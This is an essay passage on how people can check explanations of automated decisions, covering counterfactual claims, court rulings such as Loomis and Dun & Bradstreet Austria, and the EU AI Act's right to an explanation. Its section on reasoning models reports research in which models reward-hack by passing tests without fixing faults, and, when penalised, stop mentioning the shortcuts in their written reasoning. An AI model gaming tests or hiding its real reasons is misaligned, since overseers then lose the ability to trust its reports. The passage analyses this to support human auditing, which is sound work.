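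A regulator with access to the model could check the explanation by changing the man's savings and running the application again, then doing the same with his postcode. The man usually can't do this. A zero-knowledge proof could help him somewhat if the bank explains what would have changed the result. "With another 3,000 euros in savings, you would have got the loan" is a claim about the rule's output for slightly different data. The bank could prove it the same way it proves the original decision.

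Even a proven claim of this kind can mislead by omission. A different postcode might also have got him the loan, but the bank has chosen to mention only his savings. Some philosophers think an agency needn't describe how its model reached a decision as long as it can justify the decision, so they might not object to the omission. But the man could not find out that the bank was using his postcode, which may be what he most needed to know.

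### Models that write out their reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An official who used one to assess an application could pass this reasoning on to the applicant, which seems an easier way to explain the decision, but the model may not have reached its answer in the way the text describes.

Some of the evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a faulty program might find a way to pass the tests without fixing the fault. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks where such shortcuts were possible. In one set-up, they penalised a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The model still learned to take the shortcuts, but its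 written reasoning described really solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a language model that the company announced in October 2026, describes a similar problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally fallen on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results:

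| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's answers | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, when it was probably taking more shortcuts. The same reader would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three by the end.

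The penalty seems to have caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer affected the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning them at about the same rate throughout.

A public agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it trains a model to assess benefit claims and, to stop the model from using nationality, penalizes it whenever its reasoning mentions a claimant's nationality. The model may learn only to stop mentioning nationality while still using it, and the agency would then have lost its easiest way to notice the problem.

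These experiments mostly concern programming tasks, so they don't show how often a model's stated reasons for refusing a benefit would be wrong. The 36.4 per cent figure also comes from one small run under an unusual penalty, and even in that run the written reasoning included most of the shortcuts. Written reasoning is therefore useful for finding problems, since a description of a shortcut is good evidence that the model used it. It's much less useful as proof that a decision was sound, because it may leave out other reasons for the decision.

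Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. An agency could therefore have relied on a model's reasoning before anyone had properly tested it.

Judges' stated reasons are also an unreliable guide to what influences their sentences, as Chomanski points out in defence of opaque algorithms. But an auditor can test a model by giving it the same application 100 times with a Dutch name and 100 times with a Moroccan one. She can't test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the case. If the number of refusals differs between the two names while the model's written reasons mention only income, those reasons are incomplete.

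### What courts have required

The law has seldom required anything this thorough. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required sentencing reports that include a COMPAS score to carry written warnings for the judge, but it didn't make Northpointe reveal its formula. One warning is that the company treats the tool as proprietary and so has not disclosed how it weighs the factors. Another is that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't explain any particular defendant's score.

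A federal court in Texas was stricter in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used a private company's statistical model to rate teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The company kept its formulas secret, so the teachers couldn't recalculate their scores. The scores also depended on one another, so a mistake in one teacher's score could affect everyone else's.

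The judge let the teachers' constitutional due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought the company could keep its trade secrets, but that the district would have to stop using the scores in this way if secrecy made a fair procedure impossible. The two sides later settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

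The two courts differed over what a person must be able to check. Loomis could check his answers to the questions, and the Wisconsin court thought that was enough. The Texas judge thought teachers should also be able to check the calculation. Zero-knowledge proofs might have met much of that demand without revealing the formulas, but they wouldn't have helped a teacher who objected that test results were a bad measure of teaching.

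The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information" about automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An automated assessment had rated a woman a poor credit risk when she sought a mobile phone contract. According to BEUC, the company that assessed her refused to explain the rating, partly on the grounds that its methods were trade secrets.

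The Court held that she had a genuine right to an explanation. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

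The Court, as quoted by BEUC, requires the company to explain how it obtained the result of the "actual" profiling. A plausible justification that a second program wrote afterwards would probably not meet this requirement unless it also described what the first program did. But the woman still couldn't easily tell whether the company's account was accurate unless a regulator or court examined the system.

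### The right in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. It covers listed high-risk systems, including many used for credit scoring, public benefits, hiring and law enforcement. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

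In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, did not change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives the original date for Article 86 as 2 August 2026.

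It's less clear whether people can use the right before December 2027, because the rule that classifies the listed systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk yet, so nobody can use Article 86 against the bank. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that the legislature would have postponed the right if it had wanted to.

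The amended Act generally applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their designs change significantly afterwards. The bank could therefore keep an old scoring model unchanged and argue that it never has to explain it under Article 86, though its customers might still have rights under data protection law. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

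The amended Act also lets the EU's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, order companies to explain them and give it access to them. The Office can fine companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Companies owe this duty of accuracy to the regulator, so a woman who suspects that her explanation is false would have to persuade an authority to investigate.

BEUC recommends that people first request an explanation and then, if the answer suggests a breach of the Act, complain to the national authority that supervises such systems. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly when they refuse to explain one. Explanations given without a request would help people who don't know that a system assessed them. The recommendations would do less for someone who receives a convincing but false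 explanation, since nothing in it would suggest a breach.

### Reasons people can recognise

Abiri argues that lawmakers should treat perceived legitimacy as a goal of its own, alongside safety and accuracy. Where nobody can explain every decision, Abiri proposes that agencies instead publish stable principles stating what a system is for and what it will not do, send people a short letter in plain language when a decision has serious consequences, and offer a predictable way to have that decision reconsidered.

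These proposals are sensible, and the letters and reviews would help people who can't read code. But publishing orderly rules can raise trust even when the rules are bad. Abiri cites an experiment by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, in which following legal forms made policies seem more legitimate, even controversial ones such as censoring online speech. Respect, neutrality and a chance to speak had a larger effect.

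Abiri recognises the danger of "legitimacy-washing", where organisations publish policies and set up review boards that change little in practice. Abiri expects people to lose trust once they see that such measures are for show, but this is a useful check only if people can tell. A claimant who gets a clear, polite letter that gives the wrong reason has no cause for suspicion, so the agency will keep her trust until someone with access to the model compares the letter with what the model did.
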